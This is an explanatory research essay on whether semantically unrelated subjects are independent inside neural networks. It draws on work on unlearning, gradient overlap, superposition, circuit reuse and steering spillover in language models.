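# Does semantic unrelatedness imply mechanistic independence in neural networks?

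## What does the inference claim, and what would make it true?

Two topics, facts or tasks are semantically unrelated when they have little to do with each other in meaning, like medieval poetry and plumbing. Two behaviours of a neural network are mechanistically independent to the extent that changing the parts of the network that produce one leaves the other unchanged. People who modify language models often infer independence from unrelatedness. An engineer who removes a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses expects its knowledge of contract law to survive because the two subjects are unrelated.

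The inference has a strong form and a weak form. In the strong form, unrelated subjects are always independent inside the network, so one clear exception refutes it. In the weak form, someone who knows only that two subjects are unrelated should expect little spillover (any effect, good or bad, that a change has outside its intended domain) and will usually be right. The weak form can survive some exceptions, but common or large ones count against it, especially if another measurement would have predicted them better.

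### The parts of a network, and the ways people change them

A neural network turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Training sets the network's weights, billions of numbers in a typical language model, which then stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers it computes from a particular input, so they change with every word. A neuron is one position in a layer and holds one activation at a time. Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on networks' internal workings, explains that every layer of a transformer reads from one shared vector of activations and adds its result back to it.

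A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 1 (the same) through 0 (perpendicular) to -1 (opposite). Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Interference is the effect that features have on each other because of this overlap. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, since polysemantic neurons can arise in other ways. To separate features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small additional network that rewrites a model's activations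 as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of features. Those entries tend to be easier to interpret than single neurons.

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is on an example. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A training step moves all the weights a short way against the gradient.

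Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen dataset. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute and memory. It freezes the original weights and adds a small correction, built from two thin matrices, to some of the weight matrices. The correction acts on every input that passes through those matrices, whatever the subject. Knowledge editing changes a chosen fact by directly modifying targeted weights. Unlearning trains a model to lose chosen knowledge while keeping the rest. Steering leaves the weights unchanged and adds a direction to the activations while the model runs.

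### Where people rely on the inference

Unlearning research offers the clearest example. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 multiple-choice questions on knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, along with a method for unlearning such knowledge. On Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion weights, the method lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, where guessing gives 25%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad exam-style test of general knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, and Li and colleagues concluded that the method maintains general capabilities. They also reported large losses in introductory virology and computer security, but these subjects are closely related to the knowledge being unlearned, so the losses don't count against the inference.

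The same pair of numbers is still standard evidence. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026), which redirects activations instead of retraining, reports that scores fell from 43.10 to 26.47 on the cybersecurity questions and from 58.90 to 58.05 on MMLU. A survey, *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), states as a general rule that stable performance on MMLU and three similar benchmarks "suggests effective preservation of utility".

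A steady MMLU score is direct evidence about a model's overall performance on the questions in MMLU. Concluding that the model is intact requires assuming that untested subjects are also unaffected, because they are as distant from the target as the tested ones. That assumption is the weak form of the inference. An average can also hide a large loss in one subject. If a subject makes up 2% of a test and the model's accuracy on it drops from 60% to 25%, the level expected from guessing, the overall score falls by 0.7 points, which most readers would attribute to noise. *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs* (Ko, Just and colleagues, 2025) found gaps on unrelated topics in models whose benchmark scores had held up.

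Engineers also rely on the inference earlier, when they choose what to protect. Unlearning methods usually train on two datasets at once, one to forget and one to retain. Li and colleagues used ordinary Wikipedia text as the retain set, after finding that their method worked better when the retained text differed clearly in content from the forgotten text. The method keeps the network's activations on the retained text close to their original values. Whether this also protects subjects missing from that text depends on how the network generalises.

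### Measuring relatedness

Asking people is the direct way to find out whether two subjects are related, but it does not scale to many thousands of pairs, so most studies use text embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a vector, and texts on similar subjects get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors serves as a relatedness score. Gong, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Signal in the Noise*, applied this method to SAE features from two small language models. They had another model describe each feature in words, then compared embeddings of the descriptions. In earlier work, unrelated concepts had scored roughly 0.05 to 0.30. No single cutoff for unrelatedness is obviously right, so Gong, Lai and colleagues repeated the analysis with four, from 0.40 down to 0.15.

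*RippleBench* (Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues, 2025) tested such scores against human judgement. It ranked Wikipedia articles by embedding similarity to a starting topic, then asked paid workers which of two articles was closer to that topic. The workers agreed with the ranking 85 to 97% of the time when one article was near and the other distant, but only at chance when both were distant. The scores therefore separate related from unrelated subjects in a way people recognise, but there is little reason to trust them to show which of two remote subjects is further away.

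Embeddings also produce obvious errors. The nearest neighbours of Agent Orange, the herbicide, included an album of the same name, the dye Citrus Red 2 and the blood orange. Neither people nor embeddings of descriptions can score concepts that nobody has a word for. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information, and allow that a network may use concepts with no natural human description. Two subjects could share such a concept and still look unrelated on every available measure.

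### Three meanings of independence

"Mechanistically independent" can mean at least three things, and an experiment usually tests only one.

Mechanistic independence can mean that two behaviours use separate parts of the network. This is false for an ordinary transformer if the parts are whole weight matrices, because every input passes through the same ones. The claim becomes interesting for smaller parts, namely neurons, feature directions, or circuits. A circuit is the portion of the network's computation that produces a given behaviour. The answer may well depend on which kind of part is considered.

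It can mean activation independence, where strengthening or suppressing the activations behind one behaviour while the model runs leaves the other behaviour unchanged. Steering experiments test this. Gong and colleagues measure the risk of interference by the cosine similarity between two features' directions inside the model, which they treat separately from the similarity of the features' descriptions. Two features can have unrelated descriptions and still draw heavily on the same neuron.

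Mechanistic independence can also mean weight independence, where changing the weights to alter one behaviour leaves the other unchanged. This is the sense that matters to anyone who fine-tunes a model, edits it or removes knowledge from it, because a change to the weights stays in place for every later input.

These properties do not always occur together. A behaviour may share a part with the target and still survive the loss of that part, because other components compensate. Barez and colleagues give such compensation as one reason why finding a mechanism, and even confirming it causally, does not guarantee control over the behaviour. Conversely, having separate parts protects a behaviour only from changes confined to the target's parts, and ordinary fine-tuning is not confined to them.

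### What a training step on one example does to another

A short derivation shows what weight independence would require. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) presented it in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* to trace which training examples had shaped a given prediction.

Let g(x) be the gradient of the loss on example x. One step of plain gradient descent on x changes the weights by −η g(x), where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. For a small change in the weights, the loss on any other example x′ moves by approximately the dot product of its own gradient with that change (multiply the two lists entry by entry, then add up the results). Hence

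change in loss on x′ ≈ −η g(x) · g(x′)

Take a network with two weights and a learning rate of 0.1. Let the gradient on x be (1, 0) and the gradient on x′ be (0.3, 0.95). Their dot product is 1 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.95 = 0.3, so a gradient descent step on x lowers the loss on x′ by 0.03. The same step lowers the loss on x by 0.1, so the loss on x′ falls by about a third as much without any training on x′. If the gradient on x′ were (0, 1), the dot product would be zero and the step would not change the loss on x′. If it were (−0.3, 0.95), the loss on x′ would rise by 0.03. Some unlearning methods climb the gradient to make the model worse at x, which reverses the signs of these changes.

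The formula does not refer to meaning. Training on a chemistry question affects how the model handles a poetry question unless their gradients are perpendicular. Semantic unrelatedness can reduce this effect only if unrelated subjects tend to have perpendicular gradients.

The formula holds only for small steps, because the derivation drops a term that grows with η². In the example with gradient (0, 1), suppose the loss on x′ curves upward along the first weight with a second derivative of 2. The step of 0.1 then raises that loss by ½ × 2 × 0.1² = 0.01, while the formula predicts no change. Fine-tuning also takes many steps, and the gradients change as the weights do, so two examples whose gradients start out perpendicular may not stay that way. The approximation can be very good for single steps. Pruthi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.978 between predicted and actual changes in loss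 on a small network that classifies handwritten digits. They also note that the formula must be changed for optimizers other than plain gradient descent. Adam, the usual choice for language models, is one of these, because it rescales each weight's step separately. With LoRA, the dot product includes only the added numbers, because the original weights are frozen.

Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021), in *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, connect this to the question of shared parts. They define two inputs as similar, for a given network, when a change of weights designed to move the output on one also moves the output on the other. For a simple network that does not reuse its weights, the dot product of the two output gradients becomes a sum over activations:

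similarity of x and x′ = Σ λᵢ aᵢ(x) aᵢ(x′)

Here aᵢ(x) is the i-th activation on input x, and λᵢ is large when the neurons that read this activation matter to both outputs. A term vanishes if its activation is zero on either input. Behaviours with fully separate parts therefore have a dot product of zero, and a small training step on one does nothing to the other. The converse fails, because positive and negative terms can cancel. Shared parts are necessary for this kind of spillover but do not guarantee it. (Transformers reuse the same weights at every word, which makes the sum messier without changing the idea.)

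### Do unrelated subjects have perpendicular gradients?

There is some evidence, at least in small image classifiers, that semantically unrelated inputs tend to be mechanistically independent. *The Local Elasticity of Neural Networks* (He and Su, 2019) proposed something close to this weak form of the claim as a general property of networks. A classifier is locally elastic if an update on one input changes its predictions a lot for similar inputs and little for dissimilar ones. In an example from *Envisioning Future Deep Learning Theories* (2021), training on a picture of a cat has a significant effect on how the network handles a tiger and little effect on how it handles a turtle.

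He and Su trained a network on one point, measured how much its prediction changed at a second point relative to the change at the first, and plotted this ratio against the distance between the points. On two synthetic datasets, the correlations were −0.97 and −0.92 for ordinary networks, so the effect faded steadily with distance. For networks of the same size without the nonlinear steps, they were −0.48 and −0.14. A calculation for a two-layer network suggests that this is because the effect on the second input scales with the share of neurons active on both inputs, and dissimilar inputs can activate different neurons in a nonlinear network. This supports the weak form, but in a setting where "similar" means close together in space or visually alike. Two examples of language can much more easily be alike in one respect and unlike in another.

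Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) varied task and answer format separately in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*. They took five question sets, including trivia, school mathematics and predicting a program's output, and wrote each in seven formats, including true or false, multiple choice with four lettered options, and JSON. Across eight language models from four families, different tasks in the same format had gradients with a cosine similarity near 0.4, after a correction for noise. When the same questions were written in a different class of format, the similarity was near 0.

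This result is mixed for the weak form of the inference. Pairs of datasets that shared neither the task nor the class of format had an average gradient overlap of −0.001, and none exceeded 0.03, as the inference would predict. But trivia and mathematics are hardly related, and their gradients were far from perpendicular when both asked for answers in the same format. Sharing a task did not make gradients more similar when the formats differed. In these data, format predicts the overlap but subject does not. The result may overstate the role of format, since Kim and colleagues computed gradients on the answer alone, and in several formats the answer is a single letter or word. Training on long documents would probably give content more weight.

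### Four routes to failure

Unrelated subjects could affect each other through four broad kinds of mechanism. These can occur together, but they leave different traces and call for different remedies.

One route is a hidden relation, in which the two subjects are connected in a way that their topic labels miss. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of two researchers whose names often appear together in the training text although their work has nothing in common. A gradient-based method that suppresses one may also suppress the other. Fine-tuning on insecure code, which can make a model give harmful answers in ordinary conversation, may be another example, if a disregard for the user's interests links the two. If any link found after a failure counts as proof that the subjects were related all along, no observation could refute the strong form. Relatedness therefore has to be decided beforehand,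 by human judgement or an embedding score, so that a hidden relation counts as a failure of the inference like any other.

Two features can interfere with each other even when their meanings are unrelated. The network represents many features as directions in a limited space, so some directions overlap, and moving an activation along one also moves it partly along the other. The size of this effect should follow the cosine similarity between the two directions. Any one overlap may be slight, so interference is most worrying when a change is strong or many overlaps add up.

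Shared machinery means that both subjects depend on the same general-purpose process, such as reading a question, choosing among lettered options or deciding whether to refuse. The gradients that Kim and colleagues measured fit this description. This kind of spillover should depend on the type of task rather than the topic, so a change made using multiple-choice questions on biology might also affect answers to multiple-choice questions on law, but not essays on biology.

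The crudest route is general damage, in which the change harms the whole model, including its performance on unrelated subjects. One older unlearning method that Li and colleagues tried for comparison lowered the hazardous biology score only from 65.5% to 59.5%, while MMLU fell from 58.5% to 45.2% and the conversation score fell from 7.33 to 1.00 on a ten-point scale. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) classes 13 unlearned models as globally destructive. All 13 lost substantial general ability, and 11 fell to the level of guessing. The sign of general damage is a loss that hardly varies with a subject's distance from the target, which Rinberg and colleagues found for two of the eight unlearning methods they tested. We can infer little from such damage about whether two particular subjects share anything, because it would appear between any pair. It is also the only route that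 a broad test such as MMLU is well suited to detect.

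## Do unrelated concepts and tasks share parts of the network?

Under Barez and colleagues' fairly strict standard, a neuron is polysemantic only if it is highly active for at least two distinct concepts and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour on both. If the two concepts are unrelated, any neuron that meets this standard is an exception to the strong form of the inference, because suppressing it to change the model's behaviour on one concept will also change its behaviour on the other.

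The weak form depends on how common and how large such sharing is, which in turn depends on why it happens. The usual explanation is superposition, whose geometry is simple enough to work out by hand.

### Five features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks on artificial data, so that they knew exactly which features the data contained. Each input is a list of numbers, one per feature. A feature is zero on most inputs and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes this list into a shorter list of activations and then tries to reconstruct the original:

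h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here x is the list of features, h is the compressed version, and each column of the matrix W is the direction that represents one feature. Multiplying h by Wᵀ reads the features back by taking the dot product of h with each direction. The list b holds one adjustable constant per feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

Without the ReLU, such a network never gains by representing more features than it has dimensions. With five features and two dimensions, it keeps the two most important features and drops the other three. The version with the ReLU does the same when the features are active most of the time, but it keeps all five when they are rarely active. If the five are also equally important, their directions form a regular pentagon.

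Some arithmetic shows why this works. The five directions sit 72 degrees apart, so neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.31 and directions two places apart have −0.81. Suppose that only the first feature is active, at full strength, and that all directions have length 1. Reading back the five features gives 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU turns the negative values into zero. A constant of −0.31 on every feature also removes the two small positive values and leaves 0.69 for the first feature, which the network can restore to 1 by using slightly longer directions. (A feature at half strength still comes back too weak, so the scheme has a cost even here.)

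The reconstruction can fail badly when two features are active at once. If the first and third are active, the output for each is 1 − 0.81 − 0.31 = −0.12, which becomes zero. The output for the second feature, which is absent, is 0.31 + 0.31 − 0.31 = 0.31. The reconstruction therefore omits both features that are present and includes one that is not. But if each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more are active together on only about 2% of inputs, so these errors add little to the loss.

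The overlap also affects behaviour. When Elhage and colleagues attacked their networks with small input changes chosen to do the most harm, they found that vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed, and that it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Still, not all features interfered with each other. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features settled into small groups, such as opposite pairs, triangles and pentagons. Features in different groups were perpendicular, so they did not interfere. Elhage and colleagues suspect that this neat grouping is partly peculiar to the toy model.

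### Thousands of dimensions

A language model has far more room. Many models with seven or eight billion weights use activation vectors of 4,096 numbers. Two random directions in that many dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. At most 4,096 directions can be exactly perpendicular, but vastly more can fit with overlaps this small, so one active feature hardly disturbs another.

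Many features are active at once, though. If 100 unrelated features are active at full strength and their overlaps have random signs, the overlaps partly cancel and their sum grows with the square root of their number. The sum is typically √100/64, or about 0.16, roughly a sixth of the reading from a feature that is present. Pushing a single feature to ten times its normal strength, as a steering experiment might, would shift the reading of a typical unrelated feature by the same amount.

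Among a million random directions, the one that aligns best with a given direction has a cosine similarity with it of about 0.08, five times the typical overlap. If features' directions are random, their meanings don't help predict which feature overlaps most with a given one.

### Does the overlap follow meaning?

In the toy models, training did not place directions at random. When Elhage and colleagues made some features occur together, the network gave those features perpendicular directions if it had the space. With less space it put them close together, and with less still it merged them into one. Features that never occurred together tended to overlap, usually by pointing in opposite directions. As the pentagon shows, an overlap does most of its harm when both features are active, so it does the least harm between features that never occur together.

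This result weakens the inference from semantic unrelatedness to mechanistic independence. Because medieval poetry and plumbing seldom appear in the same passage, their features are good candidates for sharing a dimension. The sharing would do almost no harm in ordinary use, so nobody would notice it until someone changed the network along that dimension.

Real text may lead to a different arrangement. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) replaced the artificial features with the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing common function words. Each input records which of these words appear in a stretch of text, and a network like the one above compresses and then reconstructs this record. Words in real text are correlated in complicated ways, and the network can use these correlations. If "December" is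 present, "Christmas" is more likely to be too, so an overlap that raises the reading for "Christmas" often helps. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

The clearest case involves words associated with the Beatles. When the network received "Beatles" alone, it barely reconstructed the word. It did much better on real passages, and the surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages containing "Beatles". The ReLU and a negative constant suppressed the false positives that similar passages without the word would otherwise have caused. The months of the year formed a circle, with each month near those it often appeared with.

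In this arrangement, words with related meanings share the most, which is consistent with the inference. With only 200 dimensions, the words formed clusters such as sports terms and proper names. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions and returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights. Language models often show similar clusters and circles, which is some evidence that the same process operates in them.

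The two accounts are partly compatible, because the pattern that appears depends on the network's number of dimensions as well as on the data. In a smaller experiment with 12 features correlated in a ring, Prieto and colleagues found that the features formed a circle when the network had fewer than six dimensions, formed opposite pairs when it had six to ten, and became perpendicular when it had 12. Both patterns can also occur in one network. By one test on the 800-dimensional network, a simple linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words, while 4,073 others needed the ReLU to filter out interference.

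Even constructive interference depends on what appears together in text, which is only a rough guide to meaning. The two researchers from the *RippleBench* example could acquire overlapping directions simply because their names often appear together. The study also used a network that compresses lists of words, which is much simpler than a language model, so it shows a plausible cause of overlap but doesn't measure how much of that overlap real models contain.

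### Overlap in the weights

Superposition affects weights as well as activations. When two successive layers both store more features than they have dimensions, there are too few weights between them to set the connection between each pair of features separately. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call the resulting accidental connections "interference weights". These connections don't reduce the loss, and usually increase it slightly, but the network's output still depends on them.

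An example from the same note shows how an edit meant for one feature can change another. A network must double each of two features but has only one dimension for both. It can place them in opposite directions along that dimension and double both with a single weight. Anyone who changes the weight from 2 to 3 to triple the first feature will also triple the second, whatever the features mean, because they share the dimension and therefore the weight.

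Olah and colleagues then trained the same toy model twice from different random starting points, with 100 features in 20 dimensions. The useful connections were positive both times, while the accidental ones in the first network were unrelated to those in the second. With longer training, the accidental connections became more orderly but still did not fully match. If large models behave similarly, some spillover between unrelated subjects will depend on the particular training run, and no measure of meaning could predict it. Testing one model for this spillover would then not show whether another model trained on the same data has it too.

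Accidental connections are sometimes too large to ignore. In a more complicated toy model with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the useful and accidental connections overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. Another experiment used two groups of 100 features, with features from different groups never appearing together. Connections between the groups varied more than those within a group, and some were strongly negative. This agrees with the earlier finding that features that never appear together are the ones likely to interfere. Olah and colleagues describe all of these results as very preliminary and ask readers to treat them like remarks at a lab meeting.

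### Unrelated concepts, or the same word?

Some apparent sharing comes from words with more than one meaning. A neuron that responds to both money lenders and riversides may only be responding to the word "bank". Ait Hou and Hwa (2026) argue in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* that standard measures misclassify many such cases as superposition.

One study used 407 words with at least two clearly different meanings to compare neuron activity across pairs of sentences. Some pairs used the same word in different senses, and others used different words with the same sense. In all nine models, which ranged from 110 million to 70 billion weights, sharing a word produced more overlap than sharing a meaning. In the largest model, the average cosine similarity was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning. Even with sparse autoencoders, 18 to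 36% of the active features failed to distinguish between senses, depending on the model and layer.

Estimates of how much polysemanticity shared word forms explain depend on the measure. About 57% of the input pairs that activated supposedly polysemantic neurons shared a word, but the test data consisted of ambiguous words, so the proportion in ordinary text could be quite different. When Ait Hou and Hwa corrected the standard score for word form in GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, they reclassified only 6.5% of the flagged neurons at one layer and 10.4% on average across layers. They regard this as a conservative lower bound. These numbers suggest that the objection is correct but its effect is modest, since most of the flagged neurons remain polysemantic.

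A neuron that responds to the word "bank" in every sense is weak evidence for superposition, but finance and rivers still share it, so an edit that changes it can affect both. Ait Hou and Hwa found that shielding such neurons made knowledge edits more selective between two senses of a word, though only slightly, with a score of 0.540 instead of 0.519. A shared word form is best thought of as a hidden relation between concepts, and concepts that share one may still not be mechanistically independent, even if their meanings are unrelated.

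One SAE feature from the study has an automatically generated label about intensifying adjectives and adverbs, yet it responds to 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", and is active on 47.5% of all inputs. Inaccurate labels like this can mislead researchers who judge relatedness by comparing feature descriptions, as *Signal in the Noise* does.

The case for superposition in large language models is still indirect. The toy models show that superposition can happen and what would follow if it did. But Barez and colleagues point to earlier work in which polysemantic neurons appeared even though the network had at least as many neurons as features. They add that SAEs can recover interpretable features from a network without superposition, so the success of SAEs doesn't prove that superposition is present.

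### From concepts to whole tasks

Tasks can share parts of the network even if individual concepts do not, because a task also needs components that find, compare and copy information. The two main kinds of component in a transformer are attention heads, which move information between word positions, and MLP blocks, which contain the neurons discussed so far and transform the information at each position.

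Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, compared two tasks with different subject matter in GPT-2 Medium. In the first, a sentence mentions Matthew and Robert and then begins to describe Robert giving someone a ring, and the model has to supply "Matthew". In the second, the prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one of them. To find the attention heads that mattered for each task, they replaced a head's output on one prompt with its output on a slightly different prompt and measured how much the answer changed. They then worked backwards to find the earlier heads that fed into the important ones.

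Of the 32 most important heads across the two tasks, 25 (78%) were common to both. They overlap because both tasks use the same procedure, in which some heads detect that a word has appeared twice and later heads use this to decide which earlier word to copy into the answer. In the name task, "inhibition" heads mark the repeated name as the one to ignore, while in the colour task other heads mark the object in the question as the one to look up.

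The overlap also mattered causally. The model answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, but accuracy rose to 93.7% when Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to behave as they do in the name task. For comparison, they cite an earlier study of how the smaller GPT-2 judges whether one number is greater than another. The circuit for that task shares essentially no heads with the one for names, so tasks do not all use the same heads. The colour and name tasks share heads because they require similar steps, which their subject matter would not have revealed.

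Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, found a similar connection between two much less similar kinds of text. They searched a model with 410 million weights for heads that respond to how often each of two symbols appears in a meaningless sequence. They then gave the model sixteen English reports, such as statements that an item is open or not closed, and asked which state had more support. Removing eight heads chosen using only the symbol sequences lowered accuracy on the reports by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for removing random heads from the same layers. However, heads chosen for one ordering of the symbols sometimes reproduced the effect well for another ordering and sometimes did worse than no intervention.

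### The answer depends on the size of the part

A high overlap between two tasks means little if every pair of tasks overlaps as much. Li and Subramani (2026, *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*) tested this on six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the name task and school science questions, in five models with two to four billion weights. They defined each task's circuit as the components that contributed most to the answer on at least half of the examples. They switched off each circuit and measured the loss of accuracy on every task.

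When the parts were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, the circuits were barely specific to their tasks. Switching off a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit. With a second method for finding circuits, the gap was 5.4 points. Removing a random set of components of equal size usually did less harm, so the circuits did contain important parts, but these were mostly parts that every task needed. In one model, all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Addition was a partial exception. Removing the components that only its circuit contained eliminated 95% of its accuracy and 25% of the accuracy on other tasks.

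The results for individual neurons were very different. Switching off a task's own neurons reduced performance on that task by 29.4 points more than switching off another task's neurons, or 26.8 points more with the second method. The circuits of different tasks shared almost no neurons, except for two sets of science questions from the same benchmark. SAE features gave similar results in the one model where Li and Subramani tried them. This is probably the best evidence in this area for the weak form of the inference, because unrelated tasks shared few neurons and closely related ones shared more.

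The neurons used reliably for addition are distinct from those used reliably for Boolean logic, but the addition neurons are only a small part of what the model uses for any particular sum. Only about 4% of the important neurons on a typical example belonged to the task's circuit, because different examples of the same task mostly used different neurons. The remaining neurons might overlap across tasks in ways that this comparison does not detect. The results are also compatible with widespread polysemanticity. The models have between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons each, so a neuron can respond to many concepts while any two tasks chosen in advance still have few neurons in common.

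Whether sharing matters at the level of neurons or whole components depends on the intervention. Switching off a few chosen neurons may well not affect an unrelated task. Editing methods that rewrite a whole weight matrix in an MLP block change a part that nearly every task uses, which Li and Subramani warn may affect other behaviours. They consider their findings less directly relevant to steering, which does not alter whole components.

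Another weakness of counting overlap is that a task does not have a single definitive circuit. Li and Subramani's two methods found circuits for the same task that shared only 23% of their combined components, while one of the methods found circuits for two different tasks that shared 56%. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports pairs of circuits for the same task that shared 49 to 67% of their components but only 4 to 6% of their connections. If two circuits for the same task can have almost no connections in common, similarly low overlap between circuits for different tasks is poor evidence that the tasks are independent.

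### What a shared part does in each task

Some of the disagreement about reuse comes from treating all attention heads alike. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) examines heads whose output reflects the task at hand. On average, 73% of these heads stayed the same when the researchers posed a task in a different style of prompt. Different knowledge questions shared many of them, while unrelated tasks such as translation often used a distinct set, so related tasks do seem to share more of these heads than unrelated ones do.

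Other heads are more general. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026) studies heads that lead models to reuse material from the prompt. Searches on different kinds of relation selected different sets of heads, but these sets repeatedly contained a common core, and interventions on that core transferred between unrelated families of relations. Comparing only the lists of heads would have underestimated the sharing.

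Two tasks can be functionally linked without using many of the same parts. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) compares how models process a description of what is in a box with how they process an instruction to put something in one. The last group of heads in each circuit had little overlap, yet when the researchers transferred activations from one group to the other, the model could still identify the objects well. *Artificial Unintelligence?* (2026) reports that, for tasks that involve moving around a cycle of concepts, activations from one task's circuit could repair performance on another task, even where the two circuits shared few neurons. These results show that circuits with few shared components can still use a common format, which an intervention on activations might disturb, but they do not show that changing one circuit's weights would affect the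 other.

Conversely, a shared attention head can have different effects in different tasks. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) gave five models a set of facts about which of three points had arrows between them. They kept the facts fixed and asked either whether a two-step path existed or whether there was a direct arrow. Then they slightly changed the output of one attention head and measured how later parts responded. In one model, changing the question more than doubled an early head's influence on a later one, from 0.0107 to 0.0238 in standardised units, and reduced its influence on a later layer from 0.0446 to 0.0346.

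In two of the models, Mohapatra and Bassett also kept the written question the same and added a vector to the early activations, which changed the fact that the model used for its answer. The same heads then responded to a different fact. A head's influence measured in the current task predicted the effect of a later intervention better than an average over both tasks did, with 53.6% less error in Gemma-2-9B but only 5.0% less in Qwen3-14B. So the effect of disturbing a head in one task may or may not be a good guide to the effect in another, even when both tasks use that head.

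The name task depends on the inhibition heads in GPT-2 Medium, which are also active in the colour task. When Merullo and colleagues replaced the outputs of these heads during the colour task, the model's preference for the correct answer became 1 to 3% stronger, because the heads had been adding noise that interfered with the task. Disabling them would therefore harm the name task and might slightly help the colour task. Shared heads make it possible for a change to affect a second task, but only measuring that task's behaviour can establish whether it does, and in which direction.

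## Does activating one concept shift an unrelated one?

Steering is the most direct test of activation independence, and geometry gives a simple prediction of what it should do. Let u and v be the directions of two features, each of length 1. Adding u to the activations with strength α changes the reading for the other feature by

α u · v = α cos(u, v)

At a strength of 10, activating one concept raises the reading for the other by 4 if the cosine similarity between their directions is 0.4, and by only 0.2 if it is 0.02. The formula does not include how related the concepts are in meaning. The model's output may not change in proportion to the reading, since later layers can amplify or cancel the change.

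### Pairs far apart in meaning but close in direction

Gong and colleagues (ICLR 2026) tested this prediction on pairs of features that have unrelated descriptions but overlapping directions. They used Pythia-70M and GPT-2-Small, two small language models with ready-made SAEs of 32,768 features at every layer. They grouped features with similar descriptions and, for each target feature, drew others from outside its group at five levels of interference, from below 0.1 to above 0.4. This gave 180 targets and about 2,700 interfering features in Pythia-70M, and 480 and about 7,200 in GPT-2-Small.

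The experiment used only targets that had unrelated features at all five levels, so it measures the effect of strong overlap between unrelated features, but not how often it occurs. Strong overlap is uncommon. In one layer of Pythia-70M, 85.5% of feature pairs had an interference below 0.1.

Each trial used an unfinished sentence that one of the target's words could complete, such as "In the next week, we will go to" for a feature about places. Gong and colleagues steered along the interfering feature and compared the model's predictions for the next word before and after, using the score

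c = Σ p(t) s(t)

Here p(t) is the probability of word t, and s(t) is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of t and the nearest word that strongly activates the target. The effect is the relative change in c. In one trial, steering Pythia-70M along a feature for certain surnames raised the probability of "Berlin" by 2.5 percentage points and that of "London" by 1.2.

Pairs with more interference might also be slightly closer in meaning, even with unrelated descriptions. To separate the two, Gong and colleagues fitted a regression:

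c after steering = β₀ + β₁ × interference + β₂ × similarity of descriptions + β₃ × c before steering + a term for the type of layer

A positive β₁ means that interference predicts the effect among pairs whose descriptions are equally similar. β₁ was positive in both models, and also when the change in c was the outcome. This is good evidence against the strong form of the inference.

### How large are the effects?

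The effect sizes are less certain than the trend because Gong and colleagues report best cases. For each sentence, they tried strengths from −20 to 20 and kept the one that moved the output furthest towards the target.

Effects in GPT-2-Small were also roughly a hundred times smaller than in Pythia-70M. Excluding targets whose own directions hardly changed the output narrowed the gap to about tenfold. Greater depth can't fully explain the gap, because Gemma-2-2B is deeper than GPT-2-Small but showed larger effects. On a stricter score, which counts only the probability of the target's own words, all three models had comparable effects.

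The main score may partly reflect a shift towards a broad topic. In one GPT-2-Small example, the target was expressions of sadness, but the probability of "grateful", "blessed" and "excited" rose, while that of "bad" and "guilty" fell.

Overlap between SAE directions does not fully explain the effect either. Gong and colleagues also built steering directions from gradients at the word that most activates a feature. These directions had about ten times the effect, but the effect no longer rose clearly with interference. The target's own gradient also worked less well than those of the interfering features. Some of the larger effect could be general damage to the model. When they applied 174 such directions to Llama-3.1-8B at a quarter of the original strength, 149 of them lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

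Amplifying a single neuron generally shifted the output more if the neuron was strongly connected to many groups of features, and the shifts were largest for neurons with over 500 connections. But silencing those neurons had less effect than silencing neurons with fewer connections. A researcher who tests for independence only by silencing parts of a network could therefore miss a dependence that appears when those parts are amplified.

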